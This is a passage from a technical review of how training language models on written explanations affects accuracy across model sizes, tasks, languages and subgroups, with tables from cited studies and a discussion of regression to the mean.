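| Commonsense reading | 43.6 → 44.2 (0.6; 1%) | 56.7 → 59.2 (2.5; 6%) | 72.6 → 73.1 (0.5; 2%) |

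Reading comprehension and linguistics fit the prediction whether the gain is measured in points or as a share of headroom. On stance detection, which asks whether a writer supports or opposes something, the largest model gained the fewest points, but the smallest model gained the smallest share of its headroom. Commonsense reading doesn't fit on either measure, since the smallest model started at 43.6 and gained almost nothing.

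Every step to a larger model in this table also raises the baseline, so a shrinking gain along a row could come from either the larger size or the higher baseline. The prediction that lower baselines bring larger gains does much worse when comparing tasks at a single model size. With 0.5 billion parameters, the two tasks with the lowest baselines did gain most, but with 1.8 billion and 7 billion, the largest gain came on stance detection, which had the highest baseline. Three entries in the table also have nearly the same baseline, between 43.5 and 44.5, yet their gains are 3.6, 0.6 and 6.5 points.

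The smallest model's result on commonsense reading is probably due more to the training data than to the model. When Shi and colleagues trained it on commonsense reading itself, Align beat a higher baseline of 56.6 by 6.2 points. Training on explanations of other tasks seems to have helped it little on this one.

Shi and colleagues ran this experiment only once per setting, so the gains of less than one point could be due to chance. They highlight that the 7-billion-parameter Align model beat a 72-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned on reading comprehension and stance detection. Explanations account for little of that lead. On reading comprehension, the smaller model was already ahead after training on labels alone (80.8 against 80.0), and on stance detection its final lead was 0.2 points.

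### How noise can create the pattern

Wadhwa and colleagues' nine combinations of model and dataset look like much stronger support. The table gives each baseline and the gain from placing explanations after the label, calculated from the paper's reported scores.

| Dataset | Lowest baseline | Middle baseline | Highest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | GPT-2: 63.1, gain 7.8 | Phi-1.5: 67.8, gain 4.8 | Gemma-2B: 68.5, gain 4.1 |
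| OpenbookQA | Phi-1.5: 56.8, gain 15.7 | Gemma-2B: 58.2, gain 10.8 | GPT-2: 60.2, gain 10.1 |
| QuaRel | GPT-2: 59.1, gain 12.0 | Gemma-2B: 73.4, gain 4.8 | Phi-1.5: 76.8, gain 4.5 |

Within each dataset, models with lower baselines gained more. GPT-2 had the lowest baseline and the largest gain on two datasets, but the highest baseline and the smallest gain on OpenbookQA, so the pattern isn't simply due to one model responding well to explanations.

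Random variation would produce some of this pattern even if explanations helped every model equally. Suppose two models both have a true accuracy of 60% without explanations and 65% with them. Researchers train each one once on labels alone, and by chance the models score 57% and 63%. If both then score 65% with explanations, the measured gains are 8 points and 2 points. The model with the lower measured baseline appears to gain four times as much, although the true gain is 5 points for both.

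This is a case of regression to the mean. An unusually low score is partly bad luck, and the next score is likely to be closer to the average. The effect is built into the calculation, because the baseline appears twice. Write the measured baseline as $b = \beta + \varepsilon$, where $\beta$ is the true baseline and $\varepsilon$ is the luck of that run. The measured gain is then

$$G = a - b = (a - \beta) - \varepsilon$$

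Bad luck lowers the baseline and raises the gain by the same amount. If true gains have nothing to do with true baselines, a line fitted to the measured values will still have a slope of

$$-\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the luck and $\sigma_\beta$ that of the true baselines. When luck varies by 2 points and the true baselines by 4, each point off the baseline appears to add 0.2 points to the gain. When both vary by 2 points, it appears to add 0.5.

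Noise matters most when the baselines are close together, as they are on OpenbookQA. Its test set has 500 questions, so a score near 58% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. All three baselines lie within 3.4 points of one another, so their order could easily be due to chance. On QuaRel, GPT-2's baseline is more than 14 points below the others, a gap too large for noise of that size to explain.

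If noise were the only cause, and both kinds of training were equally noisy, scores after training with explanations would vary across models about as much as the baseline scores. The range barely changed on OpenbookQA, from 3.4 points to 3.6, but it narrowed from 17.8 to 10.3 on QuaRel and from 5.4 to 1.7 on CommonsenseQA. Explanations therefore probably did help the weaker models catch up on QuaRel and CommonsenseQA, though three models per dataset is very little evidence.

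Researchers could correct for this by training each model on labels alone at least twice, then using one run to rank the models and the other to calculate the gain. A lucky score in the first run would then have no effect on the gain. Using different halves of the test questions for the two steps would also remove the effect of luck in which questions were in the test. Wadhwa and colleagues report one score per condition, so their published results can't be corrected this way.

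### Predicting the gain from the baseline

Zhu and colleagues turned the prediction into a formula. They fitted a line to the results of their 18 English datasets, with label-only accuracy on one axis and the gain from explanation-first training on the other. The published equation has a plus sign that would imply a gain of at least 67 points on every dataset, although 11 of the 18 lost accuracy. The plot has a reversed axis, so the intended equation is almost certainly

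$$\text{gain} = 0.673 - 0.803 \times \text{label-only accuracy}$$

with accuracy as a fraction of 1. It predicts a gain of 35 points from a baseline of 40%, no change at about 84% and a loss of 9 points at 95%.

Here too the baseline is on both sides. Adding it back to the gain gives the accuracy of the explanation-first model:

$$\text{explanation-first accuracy} = 0.673 + 0.197 \times \text{label-only accuracy}$$

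Explanation-first accuracy rises only from 75% to 86% as label-only accuracy rises from 40% to 95%. The line for the gain is steep mostly because explanation-first accuracy varied much less between datasets than label-only accuracy did.

Noise can explain little of this, because the baselines differ by far more than repeated runs would. But the datasets also cover different kinds of task, and the four largest gains all came on arithmetic, where written steps have an obvious use. A low baseline may have predicted a gain because the arithmetic datasets had low baselines.

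Zhu and colleagues also tried a measure of difficulty that doesn't involve the baseline, the average length of the explanations that an untrained Llama 2 model writes for a task. Longer explanations went with larger gains. The fitted line is

$$\text{gain} = 0.0029 \times \text{length} - 0.5567$$

which crosses zero at a length of about 192. This relationship is free of the noise problem, but it disappeared when GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations. The paper suggests that GPT-3.5 may have trained on similar questions, which would distort the lengths.

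### Too strong or too weak to benefit

A model that starts near the maximum accuracy can gain only a few points. One that starts low has more room to improve, but it must be able to learn from the explanations. *Show Me How It's Done* (Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of model size separately from that of starting accuracy, because its models all scored about the same when trained on labels alone.

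They trained T5 models of four sizes on ListOps, a set of nested calculations on lists of numbers. A simple example is finding the largest of 4, 2 and the last digit of 8 + 9, which is 7. The models were trained to write an explanation before the answer. The short explanations gave only the result of each operation, the medium ones added the numbers used in it, and the long ones also described the operation in a sentence. The table gives percentage accuracy, first on mixed operations and then on a harder version where the only operation was taking the last digit of a sum.

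| Task | Model size | Label-only | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 60 million | 65.1 | 70.6 | 82.2 | 87.8 |
| Mixed | 220 million | 65.3 | 97.2 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| Mixed | 770 million | 65.9 | 98.7 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Mixed | 2.7 billion | 65.8 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Sums only | 60 million | 11.3 | 11.3 | 57.6 | 75.7 |
| Sums only | 220 million | 11.2 | 98.1 | 99.6 | 99.2 |
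| Sums only | 770 million | 10.9 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| Sums only | 2.7 billion | 11.0 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 99.5 |

The smallest model gained least from every kind of explanation. On the sums, where guessing scores 10%, short explanations didn't help it at all but raised the next larger model from guessing to 98%. According to the paper's abstract, detailed explanations helped smaller models more. This is true of the added detail, since moving from short to long explanations raised the smallest model's score on mixed operations by 17 points and the other models' scores by about 2 points or less. But explanations still helped the larger models more overall.

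These are artificial problems with exact steps, so they may exaggerate how suddenly a model becomes able to use explanations. A model trained on numbers up to 9 also scored only about 32% on numbers up to 29, with or without explanations.

Boizard and colleagues compare direct answers with long reasoning on ordinary questions, using more recent models. The table shows the gain in points from training on reasoning rather than direct answers, after training on general questions. The direct answers could contain short explanations, so the baseline is not strictly label-only.

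| Kind of test question | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, multiple-choice | −6.1 | −0.2 | +3.6 | +5.2 | +8.1 |
| General, open-ended | +16.4 | +23.5 | +12.5 | +14.0 | +8.1 |
| Mathematics, multiple-choice | +1.3 | +14.8 | +10.6 | +21.8 | +14.7 |
| Mathematics, open-ended | +4.7 | +19.6 | +15.5 | +21.3 | +21.1 |

On general multiple-choice questions, reasoning hurt the smallest model and helped the largest, the opposite of the prediction. The baseline rose from 49.6% in the smallest model to 82.3% in the largest, while the effect of reasoning went from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 8.1, or 46% of the remaining gap to 100%. On open-ended general questions, the gain peaked at 1.5 billion parameters and then fell, as expected if very small models can't use the reasoning and large ones have less to gain from it.

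Boizard and colleagues also found that the reasoning for wrong answers was 1.5 to 2 times as long as for right ones, and that small models often explored dead ends or restated the problem. Training only on mathematics hurt small models further. The 0.5-billion-parameter model then scored lower with reasoning than with direct answers on all four kinds of question, by as much as 23.6 points. The same reasoning data raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on open-ended mathematics by 14.9 points and lowered its score on open-ended general questions by only 1.6.

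Shi and colleagues' Align-trained models show a similar trend. The penalty for writing an explanation before answering shrank from 11.5 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 7.0 at 7 billion and 3.7 at 32 billion.

A student model can be weak because of its earlier training as well as its size. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* reports that small models without instruction tuning had more trouble learning from long reasoning than small instruction-tuned models. Mathematics-specialised models usually had less trouble than general ones. A student seems to need some knowledge of the subject before it can learn from worked solutions.

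Later research summarised in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) found that small students learn better from short solutions and can deteriorate sharply after training on even a little long reasoning. Ballout and colleagues' smallest model did best with the longest explanations, but those explanations spelled out each operation and went straight to the answer. Long reasoning from a large model often includes false starts and checks. A small student may need every step written out and still be unable to follow a search for the right approach.

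### Which tasks gain from written steps

*To CoT or not to CoT?*, by Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), is the best-known attempt to sort tasks by how much reasoning helps. They studied prompting rather than fine-tuning, and collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers between reasoning first and answering directly. The average gain from reasoning was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as tracking the state of a coin, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

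Starting accuracy can't explain why three groups of tasks gained so much more than the others. Those three groups rose from an average of 45.5% to 56.9%. Their baseline was about 11 points lower than that of the other tasks, but their gain was 16 times as large.

The researchers then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found much the same division. On the MMLU knowledge test, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

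To find out why, they split mathematical and logical problems into a plan and its execution. A model first wrote the problem as a program or a set of formal statements, then either gave the answer at once or worked through the plan step by step. Most of the gain usually came from working through the plan rather than from having one. Using a program to carry out the plan worked better still. Written reasoning therefore helped mainly with calculation and keeping track of intermediate results, as we would expect from the case for distilled chain-of-thought.

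Those models had little or no special training in reasoning, and the findings have changed since. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared eight models on nine datasets, mostly ones where Sprague and colleagues had found little benefit. The table shows three of the models, each with 32 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-Instruct had ordinary instruction training, Qwen3 had reinforcement learning for reasoning, and R1-Distill is one of DeepSeek's student models. Each cell gives percentage accuracy without and then with written reasoning. The LSAT is an American law school admission test.

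| Dataset | Qwen2.5-Instruct | Qwen3 | R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 87 → 86 | 85 → 84 | 19 → 86 |
| StrategyQA | 69 → 78 | 71 → 78 | 47 → 78 |
| LSAT reading comprehension | 87 → 82 | 86 → 89 | 86 → 86 |
| LSAT logical reasoning | 85 → 83 | 85 → 91 | 79 → 85 |
| LSAT analytical reasoning | 34 → 36 | 32 → 89 | 37 → 80 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36 → 47 | 42 → 63 | 38 → 61 |

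On analytical reasoning, Qwen2.5-Instruct and Qwen3 had almost the same accuracy when they answered without writing out their reasoning. Writing it out raised Qwen2.5-Instruct's accuracy by 2 points and Qwen3's by 57. A low score leaves room to improve, but it doesn't show whether a particular model can do so by writing out its steps.

R1-Distill's gain of 67 points on CommonsenseQA is misleading for a different reason. The questions have five options, so its 19% without reasoning is no better than guessing. The same model scored 86% on LSAT reading comprehension without reasoning, which suggests that it had the knowledge but had lost the ability to answer some kinds of question directly. Even with reasoning, it scored one point lower on CommonsenseQA than Qwen2.5-Instruct did without reasoning.

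This pattern appears in all three of DeepSeek's distilled models in the study. They changed their initial answer after reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with about a quarter for the other models. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as evidence that distilled models depend heavily on their reasoning. But a reasoning model's accuracy with and without reasoning can differ widely merely because it is bad at answering directly, so the proper baseline for deciding how to train a model is one that has learned to answer directly.

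Sprague and colleagues found that the answer format made little difference, whereas Boizard and colleagues conclude that format matters more than subject, with open-ended questions favouring reasoning. They disagree partly because Boizard and colleagues judge the benefit by accuracy for a given amount of compute. Their reasoning models wrote about 10 to 15 times as much text as direct-answer models on multiple-choice questions, but about 7 times as much on open-ended ones. At a fixed model size, subject clearly matters too. In models with at least 3 billion parameters, reasoning added 10.6 to 21.8 points on multiple-choice mathematics and only 3.6 to 8.1 on general multiple-choice questions.

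### Explanations as part of the input

*Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) appears to show that explanations help small classifiers and harm large ones. The study used 840 sentence pairs from e-SNLI and 750 health claims from HealthFC, a dataset for judging whether medical evidence supports a claim. Four language models wrote the explanations and were told not to reveal the label.

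Dhaini and colleagues fine-tuned four small BERT-type classifiers with model-written explanations. The classifiers gained 8 to 19 points on e-SNLI and 4 to 7 on HealthFC, depending on which model wrote the explanations. Three larger language models, which were prompted but not fine-tuned, lost 7 to 16 points on e-SNLI when given explanations. They mostly lost accuracy on HealthFC too, although explanations from Llama 3 raised it by 1 to 5 points.

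The two groups differ in training as well as size. The small classifiers were trained with the explanations and could learn how much to rely on them, while the large models first received them in the prompt. Dhaini and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the contrast. A fair test of the effect of size would require fine-tuning both groups.

The classifiers also read the explanations as input, in both training and testing, instead of learning to generate them, so another model had to write one for each test question. The results therefore don't show whether a small model can learn from explanations and then answer without them. An explanation in the input can also give the answer away. The human explanations in e-SNLI, whose writers had seen the label, raised the small classifiers' accuracy by about 29 points and the large models' by about 15.

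## How the gain differs between languages

A model usually has lower baseline accuracy in Swahili or Telugu than in English, which leaves more room for explanations to improve accuracy. But a teacher model may explain a Hindi question less well than an English one, the student model may know too little Hindi to learn from the explanation, and the same explanation may take several times as many tokens in Hindi. Any of these can shrink the gain or make it too expensive, even when the baseline is low.

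Early prompting experiments in *MEGA* (Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on 16 datasets covering 70 languages. Adding explanations to the worked examples in GPT-3.5-Turbo's prompts barely changed its accuracy on two multilingual tests of commonsense reasoning. Like other prompting experiments, this is weak evidence about training.

### What changes with the language

Teacher models can miss important expressions in languages where they are weaker. *X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Hindi comment that means "Whoever feels offended, let them comment, dogs are allowed to bark." A human annotator marked the Hindi expressions for "feels offended", "dogs" and "bark" as hateful. GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and a Mistral model picked out "dogs" but missed the other two. A student model trained on these models' explanations would learn the insult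 that also works in English but miss those that depend on Hindi usage.

The student model's exposure to the language also matters. GPT-3's training text was about 93% English, with roughly 3.5 billion tokens of French and 214 million of Japanese. Ahuja and colleagues used these token counts as a guide to the training data of later OpenAI models. GPT-3.5-Turbo recognised paraphrases with 72.1% accuracy in French and 67% in Japanese, although its tokenizer splits text in the two languages into tokens about equally well.

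Some errors come from misreading the question, and better reasoning may not fix them. Mitra and Agrawal (2026), in *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, tested models on reading-comprehension questions in Urdu and Yoruba. Replacing the text with English raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 46.0% to 85.4%, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stayed at about 44%.

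The number of tokens affects cost most directly. The OpenAI tokenizers that Ahuja and colleagues examined used about ten tokens per word for Tamil and Malayalam. Suppose an English question has 60 words and its explanation has 30, at four tokens for every three words. Tamil usually needs fewer words to express the same content, so suppose the Tamil versions have 40 and 20 words, at ten tokens per word. The table uses the processing times from the earlier cost example, 0.1 milliseconds per token read and 10 milliseconds per token written.

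| | English | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the question | 80 | 400 |
| Tokens in the explanation | 40 | 200 |
| Time to answer directly (milliseconds) | 18 | 50 |
| Time to reason first (milliseconds) | 418 | 2,050 |

Reasoning before answering adds 0.4 seconds in English and 2 seconds in Tamil. A direct answer also takes longer in Tamil, but only by 32 milliseconds, because the model reads the extra tokens in parallel. If the model reasoned in English about the Tamil question, it would answer in 0.45 seconds. The ratio between the two languages depends on the tokenizer, so developers have to measure it for the model they use.

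Reasoning can also take more sentences in some languages than in others. On grade-school mathematics, one 7-billion-parameter model wrote a median of 9 sentences in English and 20 in Telugu (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*).

### The language of the explanation

English explanations are often cheaper, and most models reason best in English. But these explanations are of little use to a reader who doesn't know English, and the student model may learn less from them about how the target language works.

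Models often don't reason in the language they are told to use. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) reports on a model instructed to reason in French about questions in 11 languages. For ten of those languages, it reasoned in English at least 96% of the time. A stronger method inserts an opening phrase in the chosen language, which the model then continues. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that this controls the language better but generally lowers accuracy, especially in low-resource languages (those with little text available for training). Swahili, Telugu and Bengali were among the worst affected.

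Training on explanations in the language of the question can reduce this penalty. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), models had to reason in that language after training on either English reasoning or a translation of it, with equal compute. For a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, translated reasoning gave average gains of 16.5% on MATH-500 and 1.2% on a test of general knowledge. Training on the paper's distilled set gave less consistent results, which were particularly poor in Chinese and French. Since every model had to reason in the question's language, the experiment doesn't show whether that is better than reasoning in English.

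*Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Qwen3 model trained on medical reasoning in three languages did at least as well as models trained on only one. The single-language models did worse when tested in other languages.

A model can also learn to reason in a new language without losing much general ability. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. The models then used the language of the question about 98% of the time, and their general ability stayed within a few points of its starting level. One family of models also used a third as many tokens, so training can offset part of the extra token use.

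The findings above concern models that write their reasoning at test time. In chain-of-thought augmentation, the model never has to write the explanation, so a long Tamil explanation raises only the cost of training. These studies did not test whether English or Tamil explanations improve answers more in that setting.

### Hidden reasoning in eleven languages

Liu and colleagues measured how much models can work out before they finish writing their reasoning. They used three of DeepSeek's distilled R1 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and 250 grade-school problems that people had translated from English into ten other languages. Each model reasoned in the language of the problem. The researchers then cut the reasoning off at every tenth of its length, from nothing to the full text, and made the model answer immediately.

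Let $a(r)$ be the share of problems the model gets right after seeing a fraction $r$ of its reasoning. The main measure is the area under this curve:

$$\text{AUTC} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,dr$$

This is the average accuracy over all cut-off points. It is high if the model can answer correctly early on. But the visible part of the reasoning may already contain the answer, in which case the model only has to copy it. The researchers therefore also measured $g(r)$, the share of correctly answered problems in which the right answer had already appeared, and calculated a latent reasoning score:

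$$\text{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\big(1-g(r)\big)\,dr$$

If a model answers 60% of problems correctly at the halfway point, and the answer was already visible in a quarter of those, that point counts as 0.45 instead of 0.60.

| Model | Measure | English | Chinese | Bengali | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | AUTC | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 7 billion | LRS | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
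| 14 billion | AUTC | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 14 billion | LRS | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 32 billion | AUTC | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 32 billion | LRS | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In several languages, including English and Chinese, the models solved about 20% of the problems on the first attempt with no written reasoning. Larger models did better in every language, but a wide gap remained between English and Swahili. On competition mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model's latent reasoning score fell to 0.03 even in English, so latent reasoning helped only with fairly easy problems.

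Some of the early answers came from memory. The researchers took problems that a model had solved without written reasoning and changed one number in each. The largest model still gave the old answer in at least one of ten attempts for 32% of these problems in English and 37% in Swahili. These figures are upper limits, because about a tenth of the changes left the correct answer the same.

Two of the study's models, the 32-billion-parameter R1 student and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, started from the same base model, but only the R1 student trained on R1's reasoning. It had a higher AUTC than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in English (0.75 against 0.70) and Chinese (0.70 against 0.66), and a lower one in Bengali (0.61 against 0.66), Swahili (0.38 against 0.41) and Telugu (0.39 against 0.49). Training on R1's reasoning may have helped the languages that were already strong and hurt some of the weak ones. This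 evidence is only suggestive, because the two models also differ in the rest of their fine-tuning and AUTC is not the same as accuracy with full reasoning.

### What dropping the reasoning may cost

Liu and colleagues did not directly test whether dropping written reasoning lowers accuracy more in low-resource languages. This is plausible, since models can do less of the reasoning in those languages without writing it out. But a low AUTC is not enough to establish it, because a model that fails in Swahili even with its full written reasoning cannot get much worse without it.

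The smallest model in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* is roughly in that position. With full reasoning, it scored 85% in English, 80% in Chinese and 10% in Swahili on the same problems. Cutting the reasoning short lowered its score by an average of 33 points in English, 27 in Chinese and 0 in Swahili, calculated by subtracting its AUTC from its score with full reasoning.

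The inference looks better for larger models. In the same evaluation, Qwen reasoning models with 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 62% and 80% in Swahili and 93% and 94% in English. If the R1 students of those sizes do about as well, cutting their reasoning short lowers the 14-billion-parameter model's score by 40 points in Swahili and 34 in English, and the 32-billion-parameter model's by 42 and 19. These estimates are rough because the two studies controlled the language of reasoning differently and may have counted attempts differently.

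*Is continuous CoT better suited for multi-lingual reasoning?* (2026) provides evidence against the inference. It compared written reasoning with CODI, the method that reasons in hidden states, after training both on English only. Both did much worse in other languages, but CODI did better than written reasoning in low-resource languages on mathematics and commonsense questions. A model trained to reason without words may avoid some of the difficulty of writing in a language it handles poorly.

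The R1 students had no such training and hadn't learned to answer directly, which distilled models are often bad at. A student fine-tuned on labels might lose much less. The inference remains untested for classification, where written reasoning often doesn't help even in English.

### Safety classifiers that reason in many languages

In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to explain whether a prompt is safe and then give a verdict. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training explanations after being given the correct labels. It also translated some of the English training prompts into Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian, and wrote explanations for the translated prompts in both English and the prompt's language. The model was fine-tuned on this data, then trained with reinforcement learning on prompts with increasingly local slang and references.

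The table gives F1 scores on two test sets that contain both safe and unsafe prompts, averaged over the five languages in MrGuard's training data and over three others.

| Classifier | Reasons first | Training examples | RTP-LX, trained languages | RTP-LX, other languages | WildChat, trained languages | WildChat, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | No | 30,000 English | 53.52 | 37.16 | 60.35 | 62.51 |
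| WildGuard | No | 87,000 English | 65.39 | 34.28 | 67.91 | 64.76 |
| GuardReasoner | Yes | 127,000 English | 78.47 | 61.35 | 80.01 | 82.56 |
| MrGuard | Yes | 30,000 English, 6,000 other | 90.95 | 86.90 | 91.45 | 92.68 |

Aegis 2.0 is the closest comparison to MrGuard because it has the same base model and English source data. MrGuard beat it on RTP-LX by 37 points in the trained languages and by 50 in French, Hindi and Swahili. But MrGuard also had multilingual data and reinforcement learning. Without reinforcement learning, its RTP-LX average fell only from 89.27 to 84.05, compared with roughly 47 for Aegis. Most of the advantage must therefore come from the explanations, the multilingual data or other differences in fine-tuning. The study has no label-only version of MrGuard that could separate these effects.

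The language of the explanations made little difference to accuracy. Part of the reward in reinforcement learning was for reasoning in the prompt's language. Without that part, the model reasoned mostly in English and scored 89.55 on RTP-LX, slightly higher than with it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, however, found in their work on Greek that models still reasoned in the right language 98.2% of the time after reinforcement learning that rewarded only accuracy.

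A second safety classifier, ConsistentGuard, allows a comparison by language. In *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 English examples. They compared a version that did not reason with two that did, one trained with a standard reinforcement learning recipe and one with their own rewards for the length and variety of the reasoning. Their F1 scores on one test of 100 prompts, all harmful, correspond to the following numbers of prompts caught.

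| Language | No reasoning | Reasoning, standard recipe | Reasoning, new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94 | 99 | 94 |
| French | 95 | 93 | 92 |
| Chinese | 92 | 90 | 86 |
| Japanese | 87 | 91 | 86 |
| Hindi | 67 | 77 | 81 |
| Bengali | 53 | 76 | 81 |

The reasoning models caught 23 and 28 more prompts in Bengali, and 10 and 14 more in Hindi. In the other languages, the changes ranged from a gain of 5 to a loss of 6. The Bengali gain is more than three standard errors, which is too large for regression to the mean to explain. But explanations aren't the only difference between the models, because only the reasoning models had reinforcement learning. The test also has no harmless prompts, so a model can improve its score just by flagging more prompts.

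On ToxicChat, which does include harmless messages, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning can widen the gap between languages. The finished ConsistentGuard scored 84.26 in English and 73.55 in Bengali, a gap of nearly 11 points. ShieldGemma, a 9-billion-parameter classifier that does not reason, scored 75.83 and 70.35, a gap of about 5.5 points. ConsistentGuard did better in both languages, but its lead was larger in English. The two classifiers have different base models and training data, so reasoning may not be the cause of the wider gap.

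### Marked words and spoken questions

X-MuTeST comes closer to changing only the explanations, although its explanations are marks on words instead of text. Rehman and colleagues had native speakers mark the words that made a comment hateful in Telugu, Hindi and English. They then trained two classifiers with and without an extra loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}} = -\sum_i R_i \log a_i$$

where $R_i$ is 1 if an annotator marked word $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $a_i$ is the share of the model's attention that the word receives. Harmless comments have no marked words, so they add nothing to this loss. It made up 30% of the total, with the ordinary label loss as the other 70%.

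| Language | Classifier | Accuracy without marks | Accuracy with marks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | XLM-R | 79.27 | 84.55 | 5.3 |
| Telugu | MuRIL | 85.98 | 87.40 | 1.4 |
| Hindi | XLM-R | 85.35 | 85.90 | 0.6 |
| Hindi | MuRIL | 82.69 | 83.57 | 0.9 |
| English | XLM-R | 82.23 | 83.49 | 1.3 |
| English | MuRIL | 83.07 | 84.33 | 1.3 |

The marks helped in all six cases, but only XLM-R's gain in Telugu is large. MuRIL, which specialises in Indian languages, started almost 7 points higher in Telugu and gained about as much there as in English. XLM-R's large gain may have more to do with its weak start than with the language. The Telugu scores are consistent with a test set of 492 comments, so MuRIL's gain amounts to only seven more correct answers.

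The datasets differ in other ways too. The Telugu comments came from YouTube and averaged 6.5 words, while the Hindi and English ones came from Twitter and averaged about 19. The researchers also converted the Telugu comments from Latin script into Telugu script. Any of these differences could affect how much the gain varies between the datasets.

The gains were much larger in a study of models that answer spoken questions, but explanations were only part of what changed. In *Enhancing Non-Core Language Instruction-Following in Speech LLMs*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to transcribe the question, translate it into English, answer in English and translate the answer back. They compared this with training the model to reply directly. GPT-4 graded the replies from 0 to 100 on two sets of questions.

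| Language | OpenHermes, direct | OpenHermes, four steps | Alpaca, direct | Alpaca, four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 31.2 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 43.8 |
| French | 36.8 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 52.4 |
| Japanese | 16.1 | 42.0 | 24.4 | 53.4 |

Japanese started with the lowest scores and gained the most, 26 and 29 points. But the written steps include a transcript, an English translation of the question and a complete draft of the answer in English, so the model may have gained mainly from using its better language. In a test on Japanese alone, removing the transcript lowered the average score from 50.3 to 44.4. Removing the English question as well lowered it to 39.6. Removing the English answer too lowered it to 28.4, so the English answer accounted for about half the gain.

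The steps also took time, because the model wrote an average of 137 extra tokens on OpenHermes before it began its reply. Xue and colleagues cut this to 30 by training it to write only the first few words of each sentence. This lowered the average score from 47.3 to 37.1, still above the 28.0 for direct replies. In the Japanese test, a model trained to do without the steps altogether lost all the gain from them and did no better than one trained directly (28.3 against 28.4). Without a matching English result, it isn't clear that this loss is larger in Japanese.

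### The comparison that is missing

Few studies train on written explanations and report both a label-only baseline and a gain for each language. Comparing Shi and colleagues' Chinese results with Zhu and colleagues' English ones wouldn't isolate the effect of language, because their tasks, models and teachers also differ. The safety studies change the training method along with the explanations, X-MuTeST uses marked words instead of written explanations, and the speech study adds translation.

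A proper comparison would use the same questions in every language, with native speakers checking the translations and a sample of the explanations. One student model would train separately on labels alone, on explanations after the label and on explanations before it. The explanations would come in two versions, one in English and one in the language of the question. All versions would have the same number of examples, the same training method and a learning rate tuned separately for each. The quantity of interest for a language $\ell$ is the difference between its gain and the gain in English:

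$$D_\ell = \big(a_\ell^{\text{explained}} - a_\ell^{\text{label}}\big) - \big(a_{\text{en}}^{\text{explained}} - a_{\text{en}}^{\text{label}}\big)$$

Comparing the gain between two languages combines four scores, each with its own noise, so it takes twice as many runs per condition as the earlier formula gives for comparing two scores. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 8 runs per condition.

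The researchers should also report how many tokens the model writes in each language and how often it fails to give a usable answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's study did not use the expected format in 24% of cases, so the scoring program had to find the answer another way. Reinforcement learning cut this to 2.5%. If such failures are more common in one language than in another, a difference in formatting can look like a difference in what the model learned from the explanations.

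## Why gains are uneven across subgroups

Speakers of different languages are one kind of subgroup. Within one language, explanations may also help a model more on texts about one group of people than on texts about another, or the model may predict better for men than for women. Few studies report such differences, and an overall score can hide them.

### What an average can hide

Suppose 90% of the test cases belong to a large subgroup and 10% to a small one. After training with explanations, accuracy rises from 80% to 84% in the large subgroup and falls from 60% to 57% in the small one. Overall accuracy still rises, from 78.0% to 81.3%, because the overall gain is an average weighted by size:

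$$\Delta = \sum_g w_g\,\Delta_g = 0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times (-3) = 3.3$$

Here $w_g$ is subgroup $g$'s share of the cases and $\Delta_g$ is its gain in points. The gap between the subgroups has grown from 20 points to 27. The overall score would still go up if the small subgroup lost almost 36 points.

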